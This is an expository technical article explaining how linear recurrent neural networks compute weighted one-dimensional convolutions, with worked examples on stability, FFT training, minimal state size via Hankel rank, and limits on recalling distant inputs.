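# Linear Recurrent Networks as Weighted One-Dimensional Convolutions, and What This Says About Their Memory

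## Recurrences, convolutions and time lags

A recurrent neural network is a model for sequences such as speech, text or sensor readings. At each step, it combines the next element of the sequence with a vector of numbers carried over from the step before. This vector, the hidden state, is the network's only record of the past. Since every state feeds into the next, an input can in principle affect all later outputs, however far away. In practice, trained standard recurrent networks tend to do poorly on tasks that require long memory, as Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2021) recount in *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs*, which raises the question of which past inputs they actually use.

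In most recurrent networks, the effect of an old input on the output depends on everything that has arrived since. In the linear recurrence, a simplified network, an input from ten steps ago affects the output in the same way whatever the rest of the sequence contains, so the effect of an input at a given time lag can be stated exactly.

### The linear recurrence

A linear recurrence is a layer that computes

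h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t the hidden state and y_t the output, and the state is zero before the first input. The state dimension n is the number of entries in h_t. The transition matrix A carries the old state forward, B writes the new input into the state, and C reads the output from the state. All three matrices stay the same at every step. A standard recurrent network would also pass the right-hand side of the first equation through a squashing function such as tanh. The linear recurrence omits this function, so each output is a sum of inputs, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient.

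In the smallest case, every quantity is a single number. With A = 0.5, B = C = 1 and inputs of 4, then 2, then 1, the first state is 4. The second is 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, and the third is 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3. Because C = 1, the outputs are also 4, 4 and 3.

If A is instead 0.1, the same inputs produce the states 4, 2.4 and 1.24. The digits of the last state are the three inputs in reverse order. With single-digit inputs and exact arithmetic, one number can store a sequence of any length this way, though ordinary double precision runs out after about sixteen digits. But the output at the third step is 1.24, and the first input contributes only 0.04 to it, a hundredth of its size. A linear read-out can only multiply 1.24 by a constant, so it cannot isolate the 4. A state can therefore contain an input that has almost no effect on the layer's output, and the effect on the output is what matters for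 memory.

### Time lags and convolutions

The time lag, j, is the number of steps by which an input precedes the output it affects. In the example above, the first input is at lag 1 from the second output and lag 2 from the third. An input's lag grows by one with each step of the sequence.

A causal one-dimensional convolution is a layer built directly out of lags. It computes

y_t = L_0 x_t + L_1 x_{t-1} + L_2 x_{t-2} + ... + L_t x_0

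where the lag coefficient L_j multiplies the input j steps back. If inputs and outputs are vectors, each L_j is a matrix with one row per output entry and one column per input entry. "Causal" means that the sum reaches only to the present and the past, and "one-dimensional" that the layer slides along a single axis, time, where a convolution for images slides along two. The whole sequence L_0, L_1, L_2 and so on is the filter.

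With the filter 1, 0.5, 0.25 and the inputs 4, 2, 1, the first output is 4. The second is 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. The third is 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 3, with each input contributing 1. The recurrence with A = 0.5 gives the same outputs, because a linear recurrence always computes a convolution with the filter L_j = C A^j B. Engineers often call the filter the impulse response, as Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2023) do in *LAUGHING HYENA DISTILLERY*, a study of how to turn convolution layers into recurrences. The name comes from the fact that if the layer receives a single 1 followed by zeros, it outputs the filter, here 1, 0.5, 0.25.

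A layer's filter shows which inputs the layer uses. The filter 0, 0, 1 turns the inputs 4, 2, 1 into the outputs 0, 0, 4, so each output copies the input from two steps earlier. The filter 1, 1, 1 turns the same inputs into 4, 6, 7, which are running totals that weight the three lags equally. The past inputs that matter in a linear recurrence are therefore those with large lag coefficients.

### Modes and stability

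The network multiplies an input j times by the transition matrix A before the input affects the output j steps later. The effect of these multiplications depends on the eigenvalues of A. An eigenvector is a direction in which A only stretches, shrinks or flips a vector, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which A scales the vector. If A has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.9, the part of the state along the first eigenvector halves at every step, and the part along the second shrinks by a tenth.

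This picture applies to nearly every transition matrix. François, Orvieto and Bach (2025) recall in *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* that A is either diagonalizable already or can be made so by an arbitrarily small change. In the coordinates that make A diagonal, the n entries of the state no longer mix, and each follows its own scalar recurrence. Each eigenvalue, together with the exponential it contributes to the filter, is a mode. When an eigenvalue is complex, its size sets how fast the mode fades and its angle makes the mode oscillate, so an input may count positively at one lag and negatively at another.

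Small differences between eigenvalues become large ones over many steps:

| Eigenvalue | Factor after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | about 10^-15 | about 10^-30 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.64 | 2.70 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 117 | 13,781 |

A recurrence is stable if inputs of limited size can produce only outputs of limited size. Emami and colleagues start from the standard result in linear systems theory that stability requires every eigenvalue of A to be smaller than 1 in absolute value, which means it lies inside the unit circle in the complex plane. With a constant input of 1 and A = 0.9, the state climbs towards 10 and levels off. With A = 1.1, it passes 1,100 within fifty steps and keeps growing, and training on such numbers breaks down. In the borderline case, A = 1, the state is the sum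 of all the inputs. Every lag then has the same coefficient, but with the same constant input the state grows by 1 at each step without limit.

In a stable network, the influence of any input eventually fades, because all the eigenvalues of A lie inside the unit circle and the powers of A therefore shrink to zero. The fading can still be slow. An eigenvalue of 0.99 leaves 37% of an input after 100 steps, and one of 0.999 leaves 37% after 1,000. The stability condition alone therefore cannot explain why trained networks favour the recent past. Part of the explanation must lie in the values at which training starts and how training changes them.

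### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Researchers first encountered the problem as a difficulty in training. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter in proportion to how much a small change in it would change the error. To connect an error at one step with a state j steps earlier, the calculation multiplies j derivatives, one for each step in between. In a scalar linear recurrence with A = a, the product is a^j, the quantity in the table above. After fifty steps, an eigenvalue of 0.9 leaves half a per cent of the signal, so the gradient vanishes and the distant input has almost no effect on the update. An eigenvalue of 1.1 multiplies the signal more than a hundredfold, and the gradient explodes. Vanishing is worse in a network with tanh between the steps, because the slope of tanh is never more than 1. Yoshua Bengio and co-authors described the difficulty of learning long-term dependence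 in 1994, and Pascanu and co-authors returned to the two kinds of gradient failure in 2013. François and colleagues still count them among the main obstacles to using classical recurrent networks. For a long time, however, the criticism was largely qualitative. In 2021 Emami and colleagues wrote that the field lacked a quantitative understanding of the problem, and they chose the linear recurrence as the case in which they could supply one.

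### Why linear recurrences returned

The other obstacle François and colleagues name is hardware. Graphics processors are fast when they can do many operations at once, but a classical recurrent network must finish each step before it starts the next. Transformers, which replaced recurrent networks in most language work, avoid the wait by using attention to compare all positions of a sequence with one another, but the computation this takes grows with the square of the sequence length. A recurrence that is linear in its state avoids both problems. Two of its steps combine into one, h_2 = A A h_0 + A B x_1 + B x_2, which is again a matrix times an old state plus a term that depends only on the inputs. A processor can merge steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so cover a thousand steps in about ten rounds. A tanh between the steps would prevent this merging. State-space models, whose name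 comes from control theory and refers to a pair of equations like the two that define the linear recurrence, revived this idea. The revival began with S4, published in 2022, which ran its recurrence as a convolution. Massaroli and colleagues explain that when a model generates text in the recurrent form, each new token takes work proportional to the state dimension and the layer's memory use stays constant, whereas an attention layer stores an entry for every earlier token. However, a layer is less expressive when its matrices cannot depend on the hidden state. Many designs recover some flexibility by computing the matrices from the input instead. Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, sorts more than a dozen such architectures, including the Mamba series, by the form of their transition matrices.

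As of late 2026, layers of this kind make up most of the sequence-processing layers in several large language models with downloadable parameters, usually alongside some attention. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, they fill three of every four layers. The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) explains that the fourth still uses attention because a fixed-size state can hardly reproduce individual earlier tokens exactly. Kimi's model card for the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 lists 69 recurrent layers out of 93. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba layers with attention for faster generation. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) describes research models with as few as 275 million parameters in which four of every five layers are recurrent. The matrices in all these models vary with the input, so a single fixed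 filter does not describe them. The fixed-matrix recurrence is simpler, and it is the case for which exact results exist.

### Two meanings of "weight"

The literature on linear recurrences uses the word "weight" for two quantities. One is the lag coefficient L_j, which multiplies the input from j steps back. The other is the scale factor rho_j, a fixed positive number that sets how fast gradient descent changes L_j. When Emami and colleagues describe a very wide linear recurrence as equivalent to a "weighted" convolution, they mean weighted by the scale factors, which in their result become small at long lags.

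Suppose that L_1 and L_20 both start at zero, that rho_1 is 1 and rho_20 is 0.01, and that the training data favor raising both coefficients equally. A training step that raises L_1 by 0.1 then raises L_20 by 0.001. If training stops early, the model makes little use of lag 20, even though lag 20 is as useful as lag 1 for fitting the data. If training continues long enough and the data determine both values, the coefficients can end up equal while rho_1 is still 100 times rho_20. A small scale factor therefore slows the learning of a long lag but does not prevent it. The trained filter depends on the data and the length of training as well as the scale factors.

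## How unrolling a linear recurrence gives a convolution

The formula for the filter, L_j = C A^j B, comes from substituting the state equation of the linear recurrence into itself. The state is zero before the first input, so the first three states are

h_0 = B x_0

h_1 = A h_0 + B x_1 = A B x_0 + B x_1

h_2 = A h_1 + B x_2 = A^2 B x_0 + A B x_1 + B x_2

Each step multiplies everything already in the state by A and then adds the new input with no factor of A. The pattern continues for as long as the sequence does, because multiplying h_{t-1} by A raises every power by one just as every lag grows by one. At step t the state is

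h_t = B x_t + A B x_{t-1} + A^2 B x_{t-2} + ... + A^t B x_0

and multiplying by C gives the output:

y_t = C B x_t + C A B x_{t-1} + C A^2 B x_{t-2} + ... + C A^t B x_0

This is a causal convolution whose coefficient at lag j is C A^j B, and the derivation is exact. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021), which introduced S4, uses the same derivation to justify training its recurrence as a convolution. Emami and colleagues divide the transition matrix and the read-out by the square root of n, so their coefficient has an extra factor of n^(-(j+1)/2). Absorbing those divisions into A and C gives the formula above.

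For a sequence of four steps, the table below shows the coefficient that multiplies each input in each output.

| | x_0 | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_0 | L_0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y_1 | L_1 | L_0 | 0 | 0 |
| y_2 | L_2 | L_1 | L_0 | 0 |
| y_3 | L_3 | L_2 | L_1 | L_0 |

The cells form a matrix that turns the whole input sequence into the whole output sequence in one multiplication. It is lower-triangular, with zeros above the diagonal, because no output depends on a later input. It is also Toeplitz, meaning each diagonal repeats a single value, because each coefficient depends only on the lag. A causal linear map on 1,000 scalar steps can have 500,500 different coefficients, but a Toeplitz one can have at most 1,000.

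### A two-state example

Let A = diag(0.5, 0.9), B = (1, 1) and C = (1, 1). The coefficient at lag j is 0.5^j + 0.9^j, so the first four coefficients are 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854. For the inputs 1, 0 and 2, the two computations are as follows.

| Step | Input | State | Output of the recurrence | Output of the convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.9) | 1.4 | 2 × 0 + 1.4 × 1 = 1.4 |
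| 2 | 2 | (2.25, 2.81) | 5.06 | 2 × 2 + 1.4 × 0 + 1.06 × 1 = 5.06 |

The convolution uses the first input directly at every step, whereas the recurrence uses it only at step 0 and afterwards carries its effect in the state. The convolution therefore needs no state, but it needs all the earlier inputs.

### The filter as a sum of exponentials

Any diagonalizable A gives a filter of the same kind as the example. Write A = P Λ P^-1, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues and the columns of P are the eigenvectors. In the product A^j, each P^-1 cancels the P that follows it, which leaves P Λ^j P^-1. With one input and one output, the filter is then

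L_j = r_1 a_1^j + r_2 a_2^j + ... + r_n a_n^j

where a_i is an eigenvalue and r_i is the i-th entry of C P times the i-th entry of P^-1 B. The factor r_i sets how strongly mode i enters the filter. A mode with r_i = 0 has no effect on the output, however slowly it fades. In the two-state example both factors are 1, and by lag 10 the faster mode contributes 0.001 and the slower one 0.349. The far end of a filter therefore depends almost entirely on the eigenvalues nearest the unit circle.

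A real matrix can have complex eigenvalues, which come in conjugate pairs. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives the smallest example, a 90-degree rotation with eigenvalues i and -i. The imaginary parts of the two modes cancel, and the pair adds a decaying oscillation to the filter. For example, suppose A rotates a two-entry state by 60 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth, B writes the input to the first entry, and C reads the output from that entry. The filter is then 0.9^j cos(60° × j), or 1, 0.45, -0.405, -0.729, -0.328, 0.295, 0.531, and so on. The layer subtracts most of the input from three steps back and adds about half of the input from six steps back. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) stores only one member of each pair, since it determines the other, and this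 halves the running time and memory of the recurrence.

The filter can't always be written as a sum of pure exponentials when A has a repeated eigenvalue and too few eigenvectors. For example, if A has rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 0), the filter is j × 0.9^(j-1), which starts at 0, rises to 3.87 at lags 9 and 10, and then fades. Changing one of the eigenvalues to 0.901 makes the matrix diagonalizable, but the filter becomes the difference between two nearly equal exponentials, each multiplied by 1,000, so a computer has to subtract large numbers to get small ones. Parnichkun, Massaroli and colleagues (2024), in *State-Free Inference of State-Space Models*, treat the missing repeated eigenvalues as a limit on what diagonal layers of a given size can express.

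### Different matrices with the same filter

Diagonalizing A is one way of describing the state in new coordinates. In general, replace the state h_t by K h_t for any invertible matrix K. The recurrence then needs the matrices K A K^-1, K B and C K^-1, and its coefficient at lag j is

(C K^-1) (K A K^-1)^j (K B) = C A^j B

because every K^-1 meets a K. The matrices change and the filter does not.

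In the two-state example, let the first entry of the new state be the sum of the two old entries, and let the second entry stay the same. The new A has rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0, 0.9), the new B is (2, 1), and the new C is (1, 0). These matrices differ from the originals, but L_0 is still 2, L_1 is still 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4, and L_2 is still 1.06.

A single entry of the state is therefore not very informative by itself, since another network with the same outputs may store something else there. Comparisons of memory have to use the filter or quantities that a change of coordinates does not affect, such as the eigenvalues. Parnichkun and colleagues conclude that dense recurrences waste parameters. A dense recurrence with n states, one input, one output and a direct term has n^2 + 2n + 1 parameters, but 2n + 1 are enough to describe its filter. For 64 states, that is 4,225 parameters compared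 with 129.

### Where the identity holds and where it fails

If the state starts at a nonzero h_{-1}, the substitution leaves one more term, C A^(t+1) h_{-1}, which Rochau includes in the closed form for a more general class of recurrences. This term does not depend on the inputs. Starting the two-state example at (1, 1) adds 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854 to the three outputs, so the last becomes 5.914. *Weight-Space Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) restores a pure convolution by treating the starting state as the result of an extra input before the first. Such an input exists for every starting state only if B has full row rank, meaning that inputs can move the state in every direction. In the example, an earlier input of 1 produces the start (1, 1), but no single input produces (1, 0).

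The convolution can't be used when the state has to be reset in the middle of a sequence. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) concerns agents that learn from stretches of recorded experience, each of which may contain several episodes. The state has to return to its starting value where a new episode begins. The recurrence can still be used, but a fixed filter would carry inputs from one episode into the next.

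Many layers add a direct term, y_t = C h_t + D x_t, which changes only the coefficient at lag 0, to C B + D. Some authors, including Massaroli and colleagues, read the output before writing the current input into the state. Under that convention, L_0 is D alone, and the coefficient at each later lag j is C A^(j-1) B instead of C A^j B.

A purely linear stack of recurrences, of any depth, is equivalent to a single convolution. Suppose the first layer has the filter L and the second the filter M. An input can reach the final output j steps later by taking i of those steps in the first layer and j - i in the second, for any i from 0 to j. The combined coefficient at lag j is therefore the sum of M_{j-i} L_i over i, so the combined filter is the convolution of the two. For example, two layers that each have the filter 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 combine into 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5. The stack weights lag 1 as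 heavily as lag 0, though neither layer does so alone.

With a nonlinear function between the layers, the network as a whole no longer has a filter. Suppose the first layer has the filter 1, 0.5, 0.25 and its output is squared. At the second step, the inputs 1, 0 give 0.25 and the inputs 0, 1 give 1, but the inputs 1, 1 give 2.25 rather than 1.25, the sum of the first two results. The effect of the earlier input now depends on the later one. Each recurrent layer still has a filter relating its own inputs to its own outputs. Gu and colleagues build S4 networks this way, with linear layers over time and nonlinear functions between them, and compare them to ordinary convolutional networks, whose convolutions are also linear.

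If the nonlinear function is inside the recurrence, even a single layer has no fixed filter, because the effect of one input depends on the others. For example, with h_t = tanh(0.5 h_{t-1} + x_t) and h_0 = 0, the inputs 1, 0 give a second state of 0.363, all of it due to the first input. The inputs 1, 2 give 0.983 and the inputs 0, 2 give 0.964, so the same first input now adds only 0.019. When the inputs are close to zero, tanh is nearly linear and the formula C A^j B holds approximately.

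Orvieto and colleagues tested how removing the inner nonlinearity affects a recurrent network's accuracy. They trained six-layer networks with nonlinear functions between the layers and changed only the recurrence. On images presented pixel by pixel, the linear recurrence reached 72.2% accuracy against 69.9% with tanh. On ListOps, a task that requires evaluating nested lists of operations, it reached 50.4% against 43.9%. On two text tasks, the versions differed by at most two percentage points. None of the versions beat guessing on the two hardest tasks in the benchmark, so these results show only that the inner nonlinearity was unnecessary on the other four tasks, and that a plain linear recurrence still performed poorly on very long sequences.

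### Training with the convolution

During training, the whole input sequence is available, so a convolution can compute all the outputs together. Computing the convolution term by term takes T(T + 1)/2 multiplications for T scalar steps. For Path-X, a benchmark task with sequences of 16,384 steps, that is about 134 million multiplications for one filter and one sequence.

The fast Fourier transform (FFT) reduces this to an amount proportional to T log T. *Caracal* (2026), a description of a language-model architecture, explains the method through polynomials. Treat the inputs 1, 0, 2 as the polynomial 1 + 2z^2 and the filter of the two-state example as 2 + 1.4z + 1.06z^2. Their product is

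2 + 1.4z + 5.06z^2 + 2.8z^3 + 2.12z^4

and its first three coefficients are the outputs. A polynomial is also determined by its values at enough points, and multiplying two polynomials in that form takes one multiplication per point. The FFT converts coefficients to values quickly, and its inverse converts the values back.

With a transform of only three points, the last two coefficients wrap around to the beginning, and the outputs become 4.8, 3.52 and 5.06. The first output would include part of the third input, which has not arrived yet. To avoid this, implementations add zeros to both sequences before the transform and discard the tail afterwards. For Path-X, the padded length is 32,768, and the three transforms take about 1.5 million basic steps, about ninety times fewer than the direct sum, ignoring constant factors.

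The advantage can shrink on real hardware. Fu, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Hardware-Efficient Long Convolutions for Sequence Modeling*, point out that FFT convolutions are often slower than attention despite needing fewer operations, because of the time graphics processors take to move data through memory. Rewriting the FFT as a series of block matrix multiplications made their convolutions 2.2 times faster than NVIDIA's standard library.

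The alternative is a parallel scan, which merges steps in pairs. It keeps the recurrence and needs no filter. Merging two steps means multiplying their transition matrices, which takes about n^3 operations for a dense matrix and n for a diagonal one, so Smith and colleagues diagonalize A first. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) reports scans more than a hundred times faster than a sequential loop. The table gives the computational complexity for a diagonal A with one input and one output, leaving out constant factors.

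| Method | Total work | Rounds that must follow one another | Memory in training | Can A change between steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence, step by step | nT | T | nT | Yes |
| Recurrence, parallel scan | nT | log T | nT | Yes |
| Convolution by FFT | n + T, times log factors | log T | n + T | No |

With a large state, the convolution uses less memory than a scan. Parnichkun and colleagues remove the dependence on the state size n by learning the filter's Fourier transform as a ratio of two polynomials, and their model trained 35% faster than S4 on average across a set of long-sequence tasks. The convolution also suits layers whose state depends directly on its value k steps earlier, such as those in *DSSMs* (2026). A scan would have to carry k old states through every merge, but these layers are time-invariant, so they still have a filter and can be computed with the FFT.

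### Generating with the recurrence

When a model generates text, each output becomes the next input. The FFT needs its inputs in advance, so a convolution must compute each new output directly from all the earlier inputs. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 1,000 more to generate, one filter needs about 1.5 million multiplications and must store up to 2,000 inputs. A diagonal recurrence with 64 real modes needs three multiplications per mode and token, or about 190,000 in total, and stores 64 numbers. According to Massaroli and colleagues, generating K tokens after a prompt of T tokens takes on the order of TK + K^2 operations with a convolution and nK with a recurrence of n modes.

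A model can therefore train as a convolution and generate as a recurrence, with the same parameters. The language model in *ResonatorLM* (2026) processes the prompt by zero-padded FFT, calculates the state at the end of the prompt directly as a weighted sum of the prompt's inputs, and continues from there as a recurrence.

A convolution that has no small recurrence can also generate tokens faster than the direct method does. *FutureFill* (Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that the contribution of existing tokens to future outputs does not depend on which tokens come next. Its algorithm computes these contributions ahead of time, in blocks, with the FFT. Generating L tokens then takes on the order of L log^2 L operations instead of L^2, with no loss of accuracy. In experiments, the algorithm was up to 1.7 times as fast as the direct method. Its fastest version still needs memory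 that grows with the number of tokens, whereas a recurrence does not.

### S4 and the layers that followed

S4 made the exchange between the two forms practical for long sequences. Its predecessor computed the filter by multiplying by A once per lag, which took n^2 T operations. Diagonalizing A would have been faster, but S4 starts from a transition matrix taken from a theory of how a state can best summarize a signal's history. Gu and colleagues proved that the matrix P that diagonalizes this A has entries as large as 2^(4n/3). For 64 states that exceeds 10^25, which makes P useless in ordinary arithmetic. They instead split A into a part that can be diagonalized safely and a small correction, and calculated the filter's Fourier transform, in which a matrix inverse replaces the powers of A. At a layer width of 512, a training step fell from 140.7 to 4.75 milliseconds. On a standard text-prediction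 benchmark, S4 generated about 48,000 tokens per second against 800 for a Transformer of the same size, with slightly worse predictions.

Layers with fixed filters are still used at large scale. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes the architecture behind Evo 2, a family of genome models with up to 40 billion parameters and a context of a million tokens. The architecture computes long convolutions in overlapping pieces.

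In newer recurrent layers whose matrices vary with the input, the map from inputs to outputs is still a lower-triangular matrix, but its diagonals are no longer constant, so the FFT does not apply. Mamba trains with a scan, while Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) build the lower-triangular matrix from products that graphics processors calculate efficiently. All three run as recurrences during generation. Mamba-3 also brings back complex-valued states, whose modes can rotate as well as decay. It solved synthetic arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing without the rotation.

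## How many states a recurrence needs to reproduce a given convolution

Every linear recurrence computes a convolution with the filter C A^j B. The reverse problem is to find matrices A, B and C that produce a given filter, such as one from a trained convolution layer. For sequences of limited length, such matrices always exist, but the number of states they need depends on the shape of the filter. A filter with a thousand coefficients that fade smoothly may need about a dozen states, whereas one of the same length with a single spike at the end needs a thousand.

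### Matching any finite filter

Suppose a convolution with one input and one output only ever processes sequences of T steps, so that only T coefficients matter. Emami and colleagues prove that a recurrence with T states can match them, whatever they are. Put T different numbers a_1, ..., a_T on the diagonal of A and fill B with ones. The filter is then

L_j = c_1 a_1^j + c_2 a_2^j + ... + c_T a_T^j

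where c_1, ..., c_T are the entries of C. Setting j to 0, 1, ..., T - 1 gives T linear equations in T unknowns. The numbers a_i^j in these equations form a Vandermonde matrix. It is invertible whenever the a_i all differ, because a polynomial of degree T - 1 cannot be zero at T different points. Some C therefore always solves the equations.

For example, with eigenvalues 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and C = (12.5, -25, 12.5), the recurrence produces the filter 0, 0, 1. The next two coefficients are 2.1 and 2.98, so the recurrence matches the convolution only on sequences of at most three steps.

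For n_x inputs and n_y outputs, Emami and colleagues build one such recurrence for each input-output pair, which takes T n_x n_y states, often more than necessary. A state that stores the last T input vectors has T n_x entries, and one that stores the contributions of past inputs to the next T outputs has T n_y. With 15 inputs, one output and 20 steps, storing the contributions takes 20 states instead of 300.

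The construction works in exact arithmetic, but with real eigenvalues it soon fails on a computer. In the example, the entries of C are already much larger than the coefficients they produce. For 20 steps, eigenvalues 0, 0.05, 0.1, ..., 0.95, and a filter with a single 1 at lag 19, the largest entry of C is about 4 × 10^12. Rounding a number that large to single precision can change it by 130,000, far more than the filter's entries, which are all 0 or 1. Sequences such as 0.9^j and 0.95^j are so similar that only huge multiples with opposite signs can cancel everywhere except at one lag. Numerical analysts call such a system of equations ill-conditioned.

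Complex eigenvalues avoid the problem. If the T eigenvalues lie evenly spaced around the unit circle, the Vandermonde matrix is the discrete Fourier transform matrix, and no entry of C exceeds the average size of the filter's coefficients. But the filter then repeats every T steps forever. Moving the eigenvalues slightly inwards makes the repeats fade. For T = 20, a radius of 0.966 makes each repeat half the size of the previous one and at most doubles the entries of C. François and colleagues cite a related 2024 result by Ran-Milo and co-authors that the coefficients needed to approximate arbitrary filters explode as the eigenvalues approach the real line.

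### The smallest sufficient state

The Vandermonde construction uses T states even for a filter that needs only one. The Hankel matrix of a filter gives the smallest number. Its entry in row a and column b is L_{a+b}, with rows and columns counted from 0, so each coefficient fills a whole diagonal running from lower left to upper right. For the filter 0.5^j + 0.9^j, its first three rows and columns are

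| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
| a = 1 | 1.4 | 1.06 | 0.854 |
| a = 2 | 1.06 | 0.854 | 0.7186 |

The third row equals 1.4 times the second minus 0.45 times the first, and each later row is the same combination of the two rows before it. The matrix therefore has rank 2, meaning that only two of its rows are linearly independent, so a recurrence with two states can produce the filter.

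In general, the rank cannot exceed n. Each entry splits into two factors,

L_{a+b} = (C A^a)(A^b B)

so the Hankel matrix is a product of two matrices. The first has the rows C, CA, CA^2 and so on, and the second has the columns B, AB, A^2 B and so on. The first has only n columns and the second only n rows, and a product of that kind has rank at most n.

Conversely, for a filter with one input and one output, r states are enough if the infinite Hankel matrix has rank r. Column b lists L_b, L_{b+1}, L_{b+2} and so on, the outputs still to come after a single input of 1 that arrived b steps ago. The state can be the list of all outputs still to come if no more inputs arrive. Every such list is a linear combination of columns, so r numbers describe it. When time advances by one step, the first entry drops out and the rest move up. This operation is linear and serves as A. Column 0 serves as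 B, and C reads the first entry. Then C A^j B is the first entry of column j, which is L_j. Ho and Kalman proved this in 1966, and Massaroli and colleagues use their theorem to find the smallest recurrence that can replace a convolution.

If only the first T coefficients matter, the remaining entries of the Hankel matrix can be chosen to lower its rank. A recurrence with n states, one input and one output has 2n numbers that affect its filter, so about T/2 states are usually enough to match T coefficients that follow no pattern. However, the resulting eigenvalues may lie outside the unit circle. For example, one state can reproduce the coefficients 1 and 2, but only with an eigenvalue of 2.

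### An exact delay

A layer that outputs the input from K steps earlier has L_K = 1 and all other coefficients zero. The first K + 1 rows and columns of its Hankel matrix have ones along the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right, and zeros elsewhere. These rows are independent, so an exact delay needs K + 1 states. Changing the coefficients after lag K does not reduce this number, because they only affect entries below the diagonal of ones.

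A shift register reaches this minimum. For K = 3, it uses B = (1, 0, 0, 0), C = (0, 0, 0, 1) and the matrix A with rows (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). At each step, A shifts the state's entries down one place and discards the last, and B writes the new input into the first place.

| Step | Input | State | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | (2, 4, 0, 0) | 0 |
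| 2 | 1 | (1, 2, 4, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | (7, 1, 2, 4) | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | (3, 7, 1, 2) | 2 |

One of the four places holds the current input, which this output does not use. Massaroli and colleagues read the state before writing the current input, so the register needs only K places in their convention.

The same register with C = (L_0, L_1, ..., L_{T-1}) produces any filter of T coefficients exactly, with no large numbers in C. The bad conditioning described above therefore comes from the choice of eigenvalues and affects only some recurrences. But the register stores the last T inputs, as a direct convolution does, so it saves no memory.

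The register's matrix A also has too few eigenvectors to be diagonalized. Setting its upper right entry to 0.0001 makes it diagonalizable, but gives the filter an extra weight of 0.0001 at lag 7. The four modes then have multipliers of size 250 and cancel at every lag except 3, 7, 11 and so on.

Exact recall also requires a large state beyond this linear case. François and colleagues cite a proof by Jelassi and co-authors (2024) that, for inputs from a finite vocabulary, a recurrence of any structure can perfectly retrieve distant inputs only if its state grows in proportion to the sequence length.

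### Approximating a delay with fewer states

François and colleagues studied what happens when the state is smaller than the delay. Their inputs are white noise, meaning independent values with mean zero and variance 1, and their error is the mean squared difference between the output and the input from K steps earlier. This error equals the sum of the squared differences between the layer's coefficients and those of the exact delay. A layer that always outputs zero has an error of 1. They prove that with n states the error is at least

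1 - n/(K + 1)

With 101 states and a delay of 1,000 steps, no linear recurrence can have an error below 0.899.

They derive the bound from the theory of rational functions, but there is also a shorter argument. Once the eigenvalues are fixed, only the n multipliers of the modes are free, so the possible filters form an n-dimensional space. A delay of j steps is a filter with a single 1 at lag j. Let g_j be the squared length of its projection onto this space, so that the smallest squared error for that delay is 1 - g_j. Over all lags, the g_j add up to the dimension, n. They also never increase with the lag. Dropping a filter's first coefficient and moving the others one lag earlier only multiplies each mode by its eigenvalue, so the result still lies in the space, and the sum of its squared coefficients is no larger than before. The space can therefore approximate a delay of j steps at least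 as well as a delay of j + 1. The K + 1 numbers g_0 to g_K are all at least g_K and add up to at most n, so g_K is at most n/(K + 1).

The best strategy is to spread the recall over neighbouring lags. François and colleagues give explicit eigenvalues that come close to the bound, for an odd number of states n = 2m + 1:

a_s = e^(-α/K) e^(iπs/K), for s = -m, ..., m

The eigenvalues all have the same size, just under 1, and their angles are evenly spaced, π/K apart. The multipliers also have equal size, and they alternate in sign. At lag K, the factor e^(iπs) alternates in the same way, so all n terms add up. A few lags before or after K, the terms point in different directions and begin to cancel. The constant α sets how fast the modes fade. A larger α reduces the error slightly, but the multipliers grow exponentially with α, so François and colleagues use α = 1. Setting α = 1/2 gives a common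 starting point for training such layers.

For K = 1,000, n = 101 and α = 1, the filter peaks at lag 1,000 with a coefficient of only about 0.05, and the peak is about 24 lags wide at half its height. The error is about 0.95, so the filter achieves roughly half of the reduction that the lower bound allows. On white noise, both this error and the lower bound are close to failure. The layer outputs a weak average of about two dozen inputs from around the right time.

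The width of the peak grows in proportion to K/n, so a state of fixed size can reach further back only by losing resolution. François and colleagues call this an uncertainty principle, the name used in physics for a similar trade-off between position and momentum.

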